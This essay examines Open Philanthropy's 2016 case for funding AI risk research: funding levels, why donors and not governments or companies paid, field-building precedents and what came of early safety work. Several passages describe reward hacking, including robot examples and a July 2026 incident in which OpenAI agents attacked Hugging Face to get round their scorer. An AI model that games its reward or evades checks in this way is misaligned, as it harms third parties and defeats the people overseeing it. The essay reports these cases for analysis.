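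Coefficient Giving's own figures are firmer. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. But these are commitments, and some cover several years. Its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, covers three years, so about $23 million of it would count toward each year under Farquhar's method.

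No comparable figure exists for AI companies or governments, so nobody knows the world total for 2026. The funders alone expected to give roughly 280 times what Farquhar found in 2016. Even allowing for double counting, multi-year grants and looser definitions, the work is far less neglected than it was when Karnofsky wrote.

The group of large donors in his description has changed less. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026, and most of its money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year. The compiler observed in July that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been giving to AI safety for a long time. Much of the growth since 2016 has come from the donors Karnofsky was advising, and large new donors have been slow to appear.

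## Why philanthropy rather than government or industry

Spending on AI risk was small in 2016, but Open Philanthropy's money and staff time would have done more good elsewhere if governments or companies had been about to fund the work themselves. Karnofsky explained in only a few sentences why he did not expect governments, AI companies, universities or other rich donors to do enough.

### Who else might have paid

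Elon Musk was the most obvious candidate to fund the field. In 2014 he had called AI the biggest threat to human existence, according to The Next Web's *Google, Facebook and Microsoft team up to clear the air about AI* (2016). In 2015 he paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's research grants, which Open Philanthropy co-funded. But by May 2016, Karnofsky wrote, Musk was putting his time and a lot of money into OpenAI. Although OpenAI also hoped to reduce the risks, it was a single laboratory building AI itself, while the institute's grants supported researchers at many universities. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. If the field had relied on him alone, its funding would have depended on his plans.

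Karnofsky did not say what constrained the government funders who were interested, but comments that the White House collected that summer suggest one obstacle was having to defend research on superintelligence to sceptics. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a selection. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI thought public funding could help researchers work on the problem early. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wanted the government to fund a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", but added that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language about a risk he considered entirely speculative.

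AI companies had skilled researchers and good reasons to want reliable products, but a company that paid for safety research would share the benefits with everyone else. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would save each of five companies $4 million. No company would pay for it alone, but splitting the cost would leave each $2 million better off. Now suppose the project would save each company only $1 million but would be worth $50 million to the rest of the world, because it makes a catastrophe less likely. The companies would save only $5 million between them, so they would not fund the project even if they cooperated, and a government or a philanthropist would have to.

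University researchers were freer to choose their subjects, but had little encouragement to study risks from advanced AI. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, told the White House that the field had advanced quickly by building things to see what happened. He thought its researchers were less in the habit of searching for ways a system might fail than they should be, a habit common in computer security. The roughly 300 applications to the Future of Life Institute suggest that many academics would take up the subject if someone funded them, but universities were unlikely to do so.

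| Possible backer | Main strength | Main obstacle in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Far more money than any foundation, and legal authority | Officials had to justify spending on a risk that many experts doubted |
| AI companies | Skilled researchers with access to the newest systems | Most of the benefit would go to other people |
| Universities | Freedom to choose research problems | Little career reward for choosing these ones |
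| Foundations | Freedom to wait, and to fail | Less money, and no authority over anyone |

### The case for a patient donor

Karnofsky's positive argument for philanthropy was that donors can support a field for years while it grows. In practice, this meant backing groups largely for their leadership and mission, before they had immediate plans for impact. A foundation does not have to earn a profit or persuade a wide public, so it can support an idea while most people still think it is odd.

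Open Philanthropy's favourite examples, the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution, fit this description. At an Open Philanthropy (2017) research event, Karnofsky said the government was certainly not going to fund the pill, and society was probably not ready for it when Katharine McCormick paid for the research. He also said that if the Rockefeller Foundation had offered proof in advance that its crop research would work, the proof would have been wrong.

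Wiblin and Harris (2018), introducing an interview with Karnofsky, wrote that both breakthroughs happened when they did only because of two donors. That is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy's *Partner With Us* gives a more modest account, at least of the Green Revolution, in which Rockefeller supported the early research and governments, companies and the Ford Foundation helped put it to use. On this account, a donor's role is to start something that larger institutions can take over.

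The comparison with AI is imperfect because Rockefeller's scientists could plant a new variety of wheat and measure the harvest, while AI safety researchers in 2016 had no transformative AI system to test their ideas on.

### Fields that donors helped to build

Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that there was ample precedent for supporting the slow growth of a field, but his staff were still looking for cases that involved technical fields. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, reported on several young fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which appeared too late to inform the original decision. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk in mid-2016 and partly because good sources were available. Choosing cases with good sources probably favours successes, since historians write more about fields that flourished.

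He looked most closely at bioethics. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but in the 1960s heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most of them did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the early money for the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for another at Georgetown University in 1971. Three years later the Georgetown institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

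Bioethicists were ready when courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did. Muehlhauser estimated that the early funders spent only $10–20 million by the end of the 1970s. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he could not be sure. The funders included a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities.

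This is an encouraging precedent for a small field that wanted to be ready before governments needed advice. But the bioethicists became influential because American doctors had left the subject alone. One historian Muehlhauser quotes argues that European medical societies kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists there had much less authority. By analogy, if AI companies and computer scientists took the risks seriously, specialists paid by donors would have less influence, though they would also be less needed.

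Two of Muehlhauser's other cases show that patient donors are not enough to make a field grow. Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) survived for decades largely on philanthropy, yet both fields stayed small. Their claims may have been too doubtful. Muehlhauser also suspected that early advocates had hurt their own cause by seeking public attention before doing much technical work and by disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields. In 2016, AI risk had a famous popular book and few ties to mainstream machine learning, so it too could have stayed small.

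### The White House reports of October 2016

The US government set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in the same month as Karnofsky's posts. The National Science and Technology Council published the subcommittee's main conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council estimated that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, more than 300 times the spending Farquhar counted for AI safety that year. It recommended that the government prioritize basic and long-term research, because companies were unlikely to pay for it.

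In NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, federal research officials also called for sustained investment in high-risk research, noting that the foundations of deep learning dated from the 1960s and took more than 30 years to produce results. This argument is very close to Karnofsky's case for philanthropy, so patience was not unique to foundations in 2016.

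The council thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The research plan called for work on long-term safety, such as ways for a system to infer its users' goals and ways to confine a system during testing, but covered the subject in one short paragraph.

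The council's forecast does not flatly contradict Karnofsky's, because he saw at least a 10% chance of a broader class of systems, and some people would call 10% very unlikely. They disagreed more about how to respond to a small chance. The council thought the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It wanted the government to deal with current problems of safety, security and privacy, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Karnofsky wanted specialists to start work on the extreme risks immediately. In a footnote, the council cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That finding is a reason to doubt both the council's confidence about the next 20 years and Karnofsky's figure.

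According to the Future of Life Institute, many speakers at the subcommittee's first conferences also advised officials to concentrate on the near term. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that officials had likened AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected they knew the comparison was too weak and chose it to avoid alarming the public. MIRI was more positive, calling the council's report "very promising" because it acknowledged the risks and recommended some long-term research. But the reports of October 2016 mostly support Karnofsky, because the government had the money and the patience but had decided to make the extreme risks a minor concern.

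### Companies begin to organise

Companies moved faster than Karnofsky's description in May suggested. In September 2016, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) describes it as a forum for public engagement and ethical discussion. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reports that scientists at the companies had discussed the idea for about a year, so the informal interest Karnofsky had heard about was already leading to the partnership. The members planned to publish research on topics such as ethics, privacy and reliability, and said they would not lobby governments for now. The Future of Humanity Institute later joined to work on "safety-critical AI".

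A partnership like this can solve the easier of the two cost problems described above, where a project is worthwhile to companies if they share the cost. It does not give them a reason to pay for research that mainly benefits others.

The companies were also hiring a few safety researchers. DeepMind had already worked with the Future of Humanity Institute on how to stop a learning system from resisting interruption. Karnofsky's three closest technical advisers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the June 2016 paper he added to his post, with other researchers at Google and elsewhere. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, told the White House that the paper identified the right challenges for making "better and safer real-world products".

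By Kozak's reasoning, companies were likely to pay for research that prevents product failures, such as a cleaning robot covering up a mess to earn its reward. A funder in late 2016 could reasonably have expected companies to take over much of the research on reliability, but had less reason to expect them to study arms races or examine their own conduct.

### What governments and companies had taken on by 2026

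One of Karnofsky's reservations about the whole plan was that companies and AI researchers might pursue "essentially all relevant angles." This has partly happened. Companies' safety teams have grown far beyond the handful of researchers they had in 2016, and they work with systems that outsiders often cannot examine as closely.

A company can withdraw its support quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, took up similar work at Anthropic, so the research continued within the industry. This episode seems to strengthen Karnofsky's case for steady support from a donor.

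Governments later set up their own institutes to test advanced models. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Both had public money and official contacts that a foundation could not match. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

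Karnofsky's doubts about governments were therefore right for about seven years, and a donor who had waited for governments to act would have lost that time. Early work on the subject also helped prepare people for public roles, as it had in bioethics. Paul Christiano, who became the American institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, had described on his blog one of the approaches in Karnofsky's 2016 list of research problems. It is less clear what persuaded governments to act, because the public success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, may have mattered more than anything donors had funded.

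Independent scrutiny is the clearest remaining gap for philanthropy to fill. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that rely heavily on donations. OpenAI could investigate itself, but outsiders would have less reason to trust the result. A company could also pay for an outside assessment, but the assessors would depend on that company for future work. Research on racing has a similar problem, because companies and governments are themselves competitors. Philanthropy is still useful for both, although it no longer has to fund the whole field.

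### Should one donor steer a public concern?

A foundation can take these risks because it does not answer to voters, customers or shareholders, but critics can object to it for the same reason. If AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution, they can fairly ask why one wealthy couple and their advisers should choose which dangers researchers study. According to a document by one of its leaders, Open Philanthropy deliberately gave key individuals "major weight" in choosing strategies, causes and grants, much as an investment firm does. The issue extends beyond AI, as nonprofit and philanthropic contributions to basic research in the United States rose from $1.5 billion in 1990 to $9.8 billion in 2020, according to official surveys cited by Fortune (2023).

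The historical cases strengthen the objection. People still argue about whether the rise of bioethics was good for medicine. Muehlhauser also describes how conservative foundations helped spread the economic analysis of law in the 1980s. By 1990, 40% of US federal judges had attended a training seminar organised by the law professor Henry Manne. The campaign was efficient, but it is troubling that so few people decided on it.

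The best reply to the objection that philanthropy is undemocratic is that in 2016 nobody was offering a more democratic way to pay for the research. The White House had invited public comments, received 161 responses, and decided that the extreme risks should have little effect on policy. A grant adds to what governments do without preventing them from doing more, and it cannot force anyone to accept the results. Open Philanthropy also left some funding decisions to others, joining the Future of Life Institute's programme only because an expert panel would select the grants instead of Open Philanthropy's own nontechnical staff.

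This reply works better for technical research than for policy. Other scientists can check a method for making AI reliable and ignore it if it fails. But Karnofsky also wanted to support institutions that would advise the public on whether and when governments should regulate AI, even if those institutions ended up arguing against regulation. A donor who pays for that advice can influence a political decision without being accountable for it.

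The reply was also stronger in 2016 than it is now. Governments have since set up their own institutes, while Coefficient Giving still expects to provide more than half of what funders give to AI safety in 2026. More large donors with different views would help. The OpenAI Foundation could become one, but much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, one of the companies that independent researchers most need to examine.

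## Whether work decades ahead could be useful

Research on a future technology wastes even a patient donor's money if nothing learned now will apply when the technology arrives. Karnofsky had long believed that AI risk was important and neglected, but his biggest reservation was that work done so early might not be useful. Even in 2016, when he saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, he wrote that it could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away.

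### Reasons to wait

For years, Holden Karnofsky gave significant weight to the argument that the important approaches to AI would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would almost certainly be irrelevant. The history of the field makes this plausible. In the 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that follow rules people write by hand. Someone who wanted to make future AI safe in 1986 might have studied how to stop those rules from contradicting one another. That work would be little help with a neural network, which learns from examples and contains no such rules.

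Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is a blunter version of the same argument. In *Transcript*, an interview the Future of Life Institute published that August, Conn (2016) replied that overpopulation is already a problem on Earth, and that people who solved it here would not have to worry about it on Mars. Conn had also noticed that researchers who told the White House to concentrate on the near term mentioned control, transparency and bias when describing their own work, and these would matter for advanced AI too. This is a good reply for problems that present and future systems share, but it does not answer Ng's point about dangers that only a much more capable system would pose.

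In the 2015 report, staff worried that early research might be redundant. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that other people might do the most important work once the dangers were closer and easier to understand. Early research could then be relevant but add little. For example, if ten people spent five years on a problem that a thousand people would later have solved in a month, their work would save only that month.

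Open Philanthropy's staff argued that some risks might come sooner than expected, and that safety research, which would take a long time to develop, might have to be mature years before advanced AI existed. Even if AI took many decades, the people who shaped the field early could influence it for a long time afterwards. The staff also noted that research on long-term problems overlapped with research on short-term ones such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment, so it could be useful even if it had no effect on the distant future. That last answer does little to justify the priority, because Open Philanthropy chose the cause for its extreme stakes and not for its effect on unemployment.

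### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In May 2016 Karnofsky gave two reasons for no longer accepting the argument about changing methods. One was his new view of how soon transformative AI might arrive. If it came within 20 years, present methods would be much more likely to resemble the ones that would matter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that research done in 2016 has a 50% chance of still being relevant if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and a 5% chance if it arrives later. If the chance of arrival within 20 years is 10%, the research has a 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5% chance of being relevant. More than half of that comes from the earlier arrival, though it is only 10% likely. The research would still probably be useless, but Open Philanthropy had written a month earlier that it would accept odds like these for a large enough success.

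His other reason was that he believed a substantial amount of work was worth doing no matter how long transformative AI would take, a view he had come to after more conversations about open technical problems. This is the stronger of the two claims, and in May he supported it only with a list of problems and one worked example, the system that tampers with its own reward.

Karnofsky explained the wider change in his thinking in a blog post on 6 September 2016, which summarises a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, from people who admired MIRI. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and would not necessarily share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's work, and he took this to mean that experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering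 to give. By 2012 he thought he knew the best counterargument, which was that people could build tools instead of the agents MIRI seemed to assume. His friends in technical fields often found this idea intuitive.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He came to think that most of their colleagues had no particular rebuttal to MIRI and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised him most. He had skimmed the book before it came out, thought it made much the same case as MIRI with more care, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. He concluded that no academic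 field was responsible for this subject, so there was no body of experts whose silence he ought to respect.

This was a sensible correction, but it has more to do with whether the risk is real than with whether anyone can reduce it. A serious problem can be neglected because nobody yet knows how to work on it. Two other changes he described are more relevant to whether early work could be useful.

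As Holden Karnofsky learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, he came to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that both techniques produce systems whose workings are extremely hard to see. He had considered these possibilities before and thought them unlikely. If he was now right, researchers already had primitive versions of the systems they would one day have to control, and could practise on them.

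Reading history also made him less strict about feedback loops, his term for repeatedly trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting. In 2007 he had thought that people hardly ever achieved much without them, and research on a technology that does not exist yet has very few. His staff had looked at 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many were impressive and how closely some followed the donor's original plan. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had all produced great value through long-term, high-risk projects with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned, often from simple premises, that women should have equal rights and slavery should be abolished.

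Karnofsky also believed that past long-term predictions had been right often enough that forecasting was not futile. He gave no data for this and hoped to publish more on it. The review of technology forecasts that the White House cited a month later suggests otherwise. Famous thinkers and laboratories are also a poor sample, since people remember the ones who succeeded. Karnofsky thought the variety of their achievements reduced this problem but did not remove it, and wrote that he would not necessarily call a reader unreasonable for still holding the view he had given up.

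### The problems he thought people could work on

In the main May post, Karnofsky named these technical challenges:

- teaching AI systems people's values, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do
- designing reinforcement learning systems that do not try to seize control of their own rewards, that avoid unreasonably far-reaching effects, and that cope with differences between the reward their designers wrote down and the one they meant
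- making machine learning easier to understand, and able to withstand, or at least detect, large changes in its inputs
- specifying formally what an AI system should do and verifying that it does it
- working out in theory which properties a powerful AI system ought to have
- several challenges connected with the approach in Paul Christiano's blog posts.

The 2015 report had already included two other ideas from Amodei and Steinhardt, who wanted better user interfaces and systems that could tell a reliable prediction from one based on confusing data.

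Karnofsky thought work on such problems could help in four ways. A solution might directly make a later transformative system safer, or it might be a stepping stone to a technique that did. The research might also clarify what people should want from AI in general. For instance, a way of measuring whether an image classifier reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong would define a goal that applies just as well to a far more capable system. Finally, the research could build a community of people who would later work on the more serious risks.

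The possibility that AI methods will change is a strong objection to the hope that early work will solve problems directly, but a weaker one to the other hoped-for benefits. It hardly affects the hope of building a research community, since researchers can learn new methods. Building a community is therefore the safest benefit to promise, but also the hardest to check, because almost any grant that pays a researcher could be said to contribute to it. Karnofsky partly guarded against this problem, since he thought such a community would be difficult to build without concrete technical challenges and that support would work best if the recipients were doing good and plausibly useful research.

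### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A much fuller list of problems appeared on 21 June 2016, about six weeks after Karnofsky's posts, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper reviews earlier research on accidents in machine learning and proposes experiments that researchers could run straight away. It groups accidents by where the process went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

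| Problem | Where the process goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | The goal can be met by cheating | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The right goal is too expensive to check often | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
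| Safe exploration | The system tries something dangerous while learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike its training | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The paper explains each problem in enough detail to show why it is hard. To prevent side effects, designers could penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. But that robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. However, doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

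Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with a cleaning robot that normally uses more bleach when it cleans more. If its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. They suggested several defences, such as keeping the system from learning how its reward is calculated, isolating it from the reward signal, and planting a deliberate loophole as a trip wire to alert operators when it cheats. They admitted that a capable enough system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it. They thought reward hacking was likely to become more common as systems grew more complex, and that it seemed very difficult to solve fully.

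For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed that a system should see its true reward only occasionally and learn to predict it the rest of the time. A robot could learn that asking "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a person's detailed inspection, and that checking for visible dirt is an even easier one. As a first test, the paper suggested teaching a system to play Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals.

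In a short note also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the cause was, and as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund. This made the paper the main public evidence for tractability, the part of his case he had found hardest to support. The evidence was not independent, because four of the six researchers who wrote the paper were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

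Outsiders' reactions are more informative. Amodei told Conn's interviewer, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that researchers had received the paper even better than he expected. Oren Etzioni, who would publish his sceptical poll in September, had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought much of the doubt among people like Etzioni had come from vagueness about how anyone would work on the long-term risks. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) calls the problems very practical and mentions that some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing reinforcement learning systems.

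The paper won this support partly by leaving aside the most contested question. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion was hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. Amodei gave Baum modest examples. A speech recogniser that works well for unaccented Americans does terribly with accents or background noise, and Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, partly because its training data included too few people of colour. Sceptics could agree that such failures deserved research without accepting that they were connected to a global catastrophe.

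Amodei answered that Bostrom's scenarios are what these same problems would look like in a system more powerful than people. He hoped that solving them in small systems would help people understand larger ones, and he greatly valued testing an idea, seeing which part of the problem it fixed and trying again. Karnofsky had found this feedback loop lacking in MIRI's work. But the feedback was about the systems of the time, and in 2016 it was still a guess whether the lessons would carry over to more powerful ones.

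MIRI was making a similar bet by then. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a talk at a 2016 effective altruism conference, presents a new research agenda alongside MIRI's older, more mathematical work. The agenda assumes that artificial general intelligence may share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. Both kinds of work can answer the objection that methods may change. Abstract mathematics might remain useful after any change of method. Research on current systems is useful only if the methods last, but researchers can find out much sooner whether it works.

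### Two possible worlds

In his 2017 talk, Dewey argued for starting early by comparing two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as something of a surprise, and few people have spent much of their careers thinking about its long-term consequences. In the other, professionals have worked on the subject for a while and criticised one another's ideas, and the field includes some of the best people in policy and machine learning. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second world, which the project planned to bring about by making the relevant fields larger and better.

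Dewey also had a practical reason for aiming at growth in the field. Nobody can run repeated experiments to see which grants improve the long-term future, but a funder can track how a field grows. He said growth was not certain to be the right goal, but it at least gave the project something to measure. As in the bleach example, a funder who rewards growth may get a bigger field that is no better prepared.

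The comparison also overstates what Open Philanthropy's choice could change. Some people would have entered the field anyway as AI improved, so its money could change only how many experts there would be by a given date and how much experience they would have. That would matter a great deal if advanced AI arrived early and much less if it took 50 years.

Dewey said that a major test for the project's grants was whether they would be useful if artificial general intelligence were developed within about 20 years, since the project increasingly believed it could make the biggest difference in that case. Supporting PhD students passes the test easily, because they already have many of the skills they need and could be experienced researchers within a decade. A theory that needs 40 years of development fails it, however important it might eventually be.

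When asked about slowing AI down, Dewey said that, in his experience, researchers needed AI systems with a certain amount of capability to do a lot of the research on safety. If so, that favours waiting, because some of the most valuable work could not begin in 2017, however much funding it had. He also argued that if the worst case was building a field and finding the problems easier than expected, "that seems pretty good". This argument leaves out what the money and the researchers could have achieved elsewhere.

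### When an hour of work is worth most

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a July 2014 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, started from a problem he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see its shape or know how to tackle it. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. For specific research, Ord thought it quite plausible that an hour now was worth less than a tenth as much as an hour later.

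Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. Changing a movement's direction does more good before it has gone far the wrong way. Early training brings benefits for more years, and an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord also mentioned that some projects have serial depth, meaning that people must complete their stages in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least certain about this effect, because the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most.

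Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on direction, training and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, makes the subject academically respectable or keeps a movement going. These exceptions cover much of what Karnofsky wanted to fund. The two men focused on different results from the same survey of AI researchers. Ord used the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, which were 2040 for the whole group and 2050 for the leading researchers, and concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Karnofsky was more interested in the dates by which they saw a 10% chance.

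In a 2015 paper, *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at Oxford, argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early, and on risks that might come early. His reasons were that nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem in future. Those people can deal with AI if it takes a long time, but if it comes soon, only the work done now will count. An unlikely early arrival can therefore deserve more attention than its probability suggests.

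An example with invented numbers combines these ideas. A funder can pay for one year of a skilled person's time, and there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 15 years. If it arrives later, research done now is worth 1 point and research done in 15 years is worth 10, roughly as Ord suggested. If it arrives sooner, research done now is worth 10 points, because methods will have changed less, and money saved for later is worth nothing. The person could also spend the year training others. Training others would yield two extra years of later research if AI arrives later, but only 5 points if it arrives sooner, because the trainees would have little time. The field may also become so crowded that each extra year of later research achieves only a tenth as much.

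| Use of the year | AI within 15 years | AI later, small field | AI later, crowded field | Average, small field | Average, crowded field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research now | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Research in 15 years | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Train people now | 5 | 20 | 2 | 18.5 | 2.3 |

Waiting is almost five times as good as doing research now if the field stays small, but only about half as good if it becomes crowded. The worry in the 2015 report therefore also counts against waiting, because a donor gains less by saving money for later if more people will be working on the problem then. Even if later researchers would have repeated all of the early research, making it worth nothing when AI comes late, research now averages 1.0 point, still slightly more than waiting.

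Training comes out ahead in both cases at these odds, which supports the project's emphasis on building a field. It would not if the trainees would have joined anyway. In the crowded case, direct research becomes worth more than training once the chance of AI within 15 years rises above about 17%. Ord and Karnofsky could therefore give different advice even if that chance were the only figure here they disagreed on.

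The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical, arguing in 2017 that only the prospect of a sudden takeoff, in which an AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, could justify much effort at that time. If AI improved gradually, he thought, people could deal with problems as they appeared, when they would know more and have better tools. This is a serious challenge to Karnofsky's case, which did not rely on a sudden takeoff. But gradual progress helps only if people can find solutions as fast as the problems grow. A research method may take years to go from a first experiment to a product, as did one that researchers were testing when Hanson wrote, and developers in a race may not wait for it.

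### What became of the early research

Ten years later, the argument that methods would change has held up poorly. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on large amounts of data and then improved by reinforcement learning, the two techniques that had impressed Karnofsky. There were large changes in between, including the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. But someone who studied in 2016 how to train neural networks safely did not have to start again.

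Learning from human feedback is the clearest success. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict those judgements, and its predictions served as the system's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, although nobody had specified what counts as a backflip. The method also worked on Atari games. The experiment was very close to one that Amodei and colleagues had proposed a year earlier under scalable oversight.

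Dewey praised the result in his 2017 talk and connected it with Christiano's ideas, which were on Karnofsky's list of approaches. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method, and other companies adopted it. So within seven years, a line of research that Karnofsky singled out in May 2016 was shaping the behaviour of products with millions of users.

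Open Philanthropy cannot claim much credit for this. Dewey said that Open Philanthropy was neither funding the collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind nor directly involved in it. The idea of learning a reward from human judgements was also older than 2016, and Amodei and colleagues cited an earlier study of it. Because the method made chatbots much more useful, companies would probably have developed it eventually for commercial reasons. Its success is strong evidence that early technical work can be useful, but weaker evidence that a philanthropist had to pay for it.

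The method did not solve the problem of oversight either, because it depends on people's ability to judge what a system has done. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced this problem when they had to rely on an AI model to read the records. Amodei and colleagues had described it in 2016, using the example of a robot that comes across a stray phone.

Their prediction that reward hacking would become more common also looks right, but predicting it did not prevent it. They had suggested isolating a system from its reward signal and hiding how its reward worked. In July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face because they did not know how the scorer worked. Hiding how a scorer works is a poor defence if the system can look for the answer elsewhere.

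Other items on the 2016 lists have had less influence so far. Companies generally train their models on human ratings, written principles and automatic checks instead of inferring values from behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. Nobody can formally prove that a leading language model will behave well. Penalties for side effects have not become a standard part of training chatbots. They are easiest to calculate in a small simulated room, where a programmer can list everything that might change. MIRI's more mathematical research has had little visible influence on how companies build AI. Research on seeing inside neural networks continued, and Olah became one of its leading figures at Anthropic, but people still cannot read a large model's reasoning reliably enough to be sure what it will do.

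*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticised the categories themselves. It compared three of the five problems with real cases that fitted the descriptions, and found difficulties that the 2016 framework did not adequately address. This is roughly what Ord's point about nearsightedness would suggest, since early researchers found some of the right problems but could not foresee all the circumstances in which people would meet them.

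Karnofsky's hope that a research community would exist in time has held up better than most of the individual techniques. Of the six researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei went on to run Anthropic, Olah joined him there, Christiano led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and John Schulman helped develop ChatGPT. All of them were interested in the subject before Open Philanthropy made it a priority, so their careers show what people who enter the field early can achieve, but not how many more a grant could add.

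## Whether people or money held the field back

A grant can add a researcher to a field only if someone suitable wants to do the work but lacks the money. In 2016, Karnofsky was unsure how often this was the case in AI risk. His main post that May makes three separate claims about what was scarce, which are easy to misread as one general claim that the field had enough money and too few people.

| What was scarce | Where Open Philanthropy made the claim | What would relieve the shortage |
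|---|---|---|
| Senior staff time at Open Philanthropy | Main May 2016 post | Hiring grantmakers, or letting others choose the grants |
| Shovel-ready grants, which staff could investigate and recommend quickly | Main May 2016 post | Finding researchers and helping them plan projects |
| People with strong technical backgrounds who thought about the risks | The 2015 report, and again in the main May 2016 post | Fellowships, training and academic jobs |

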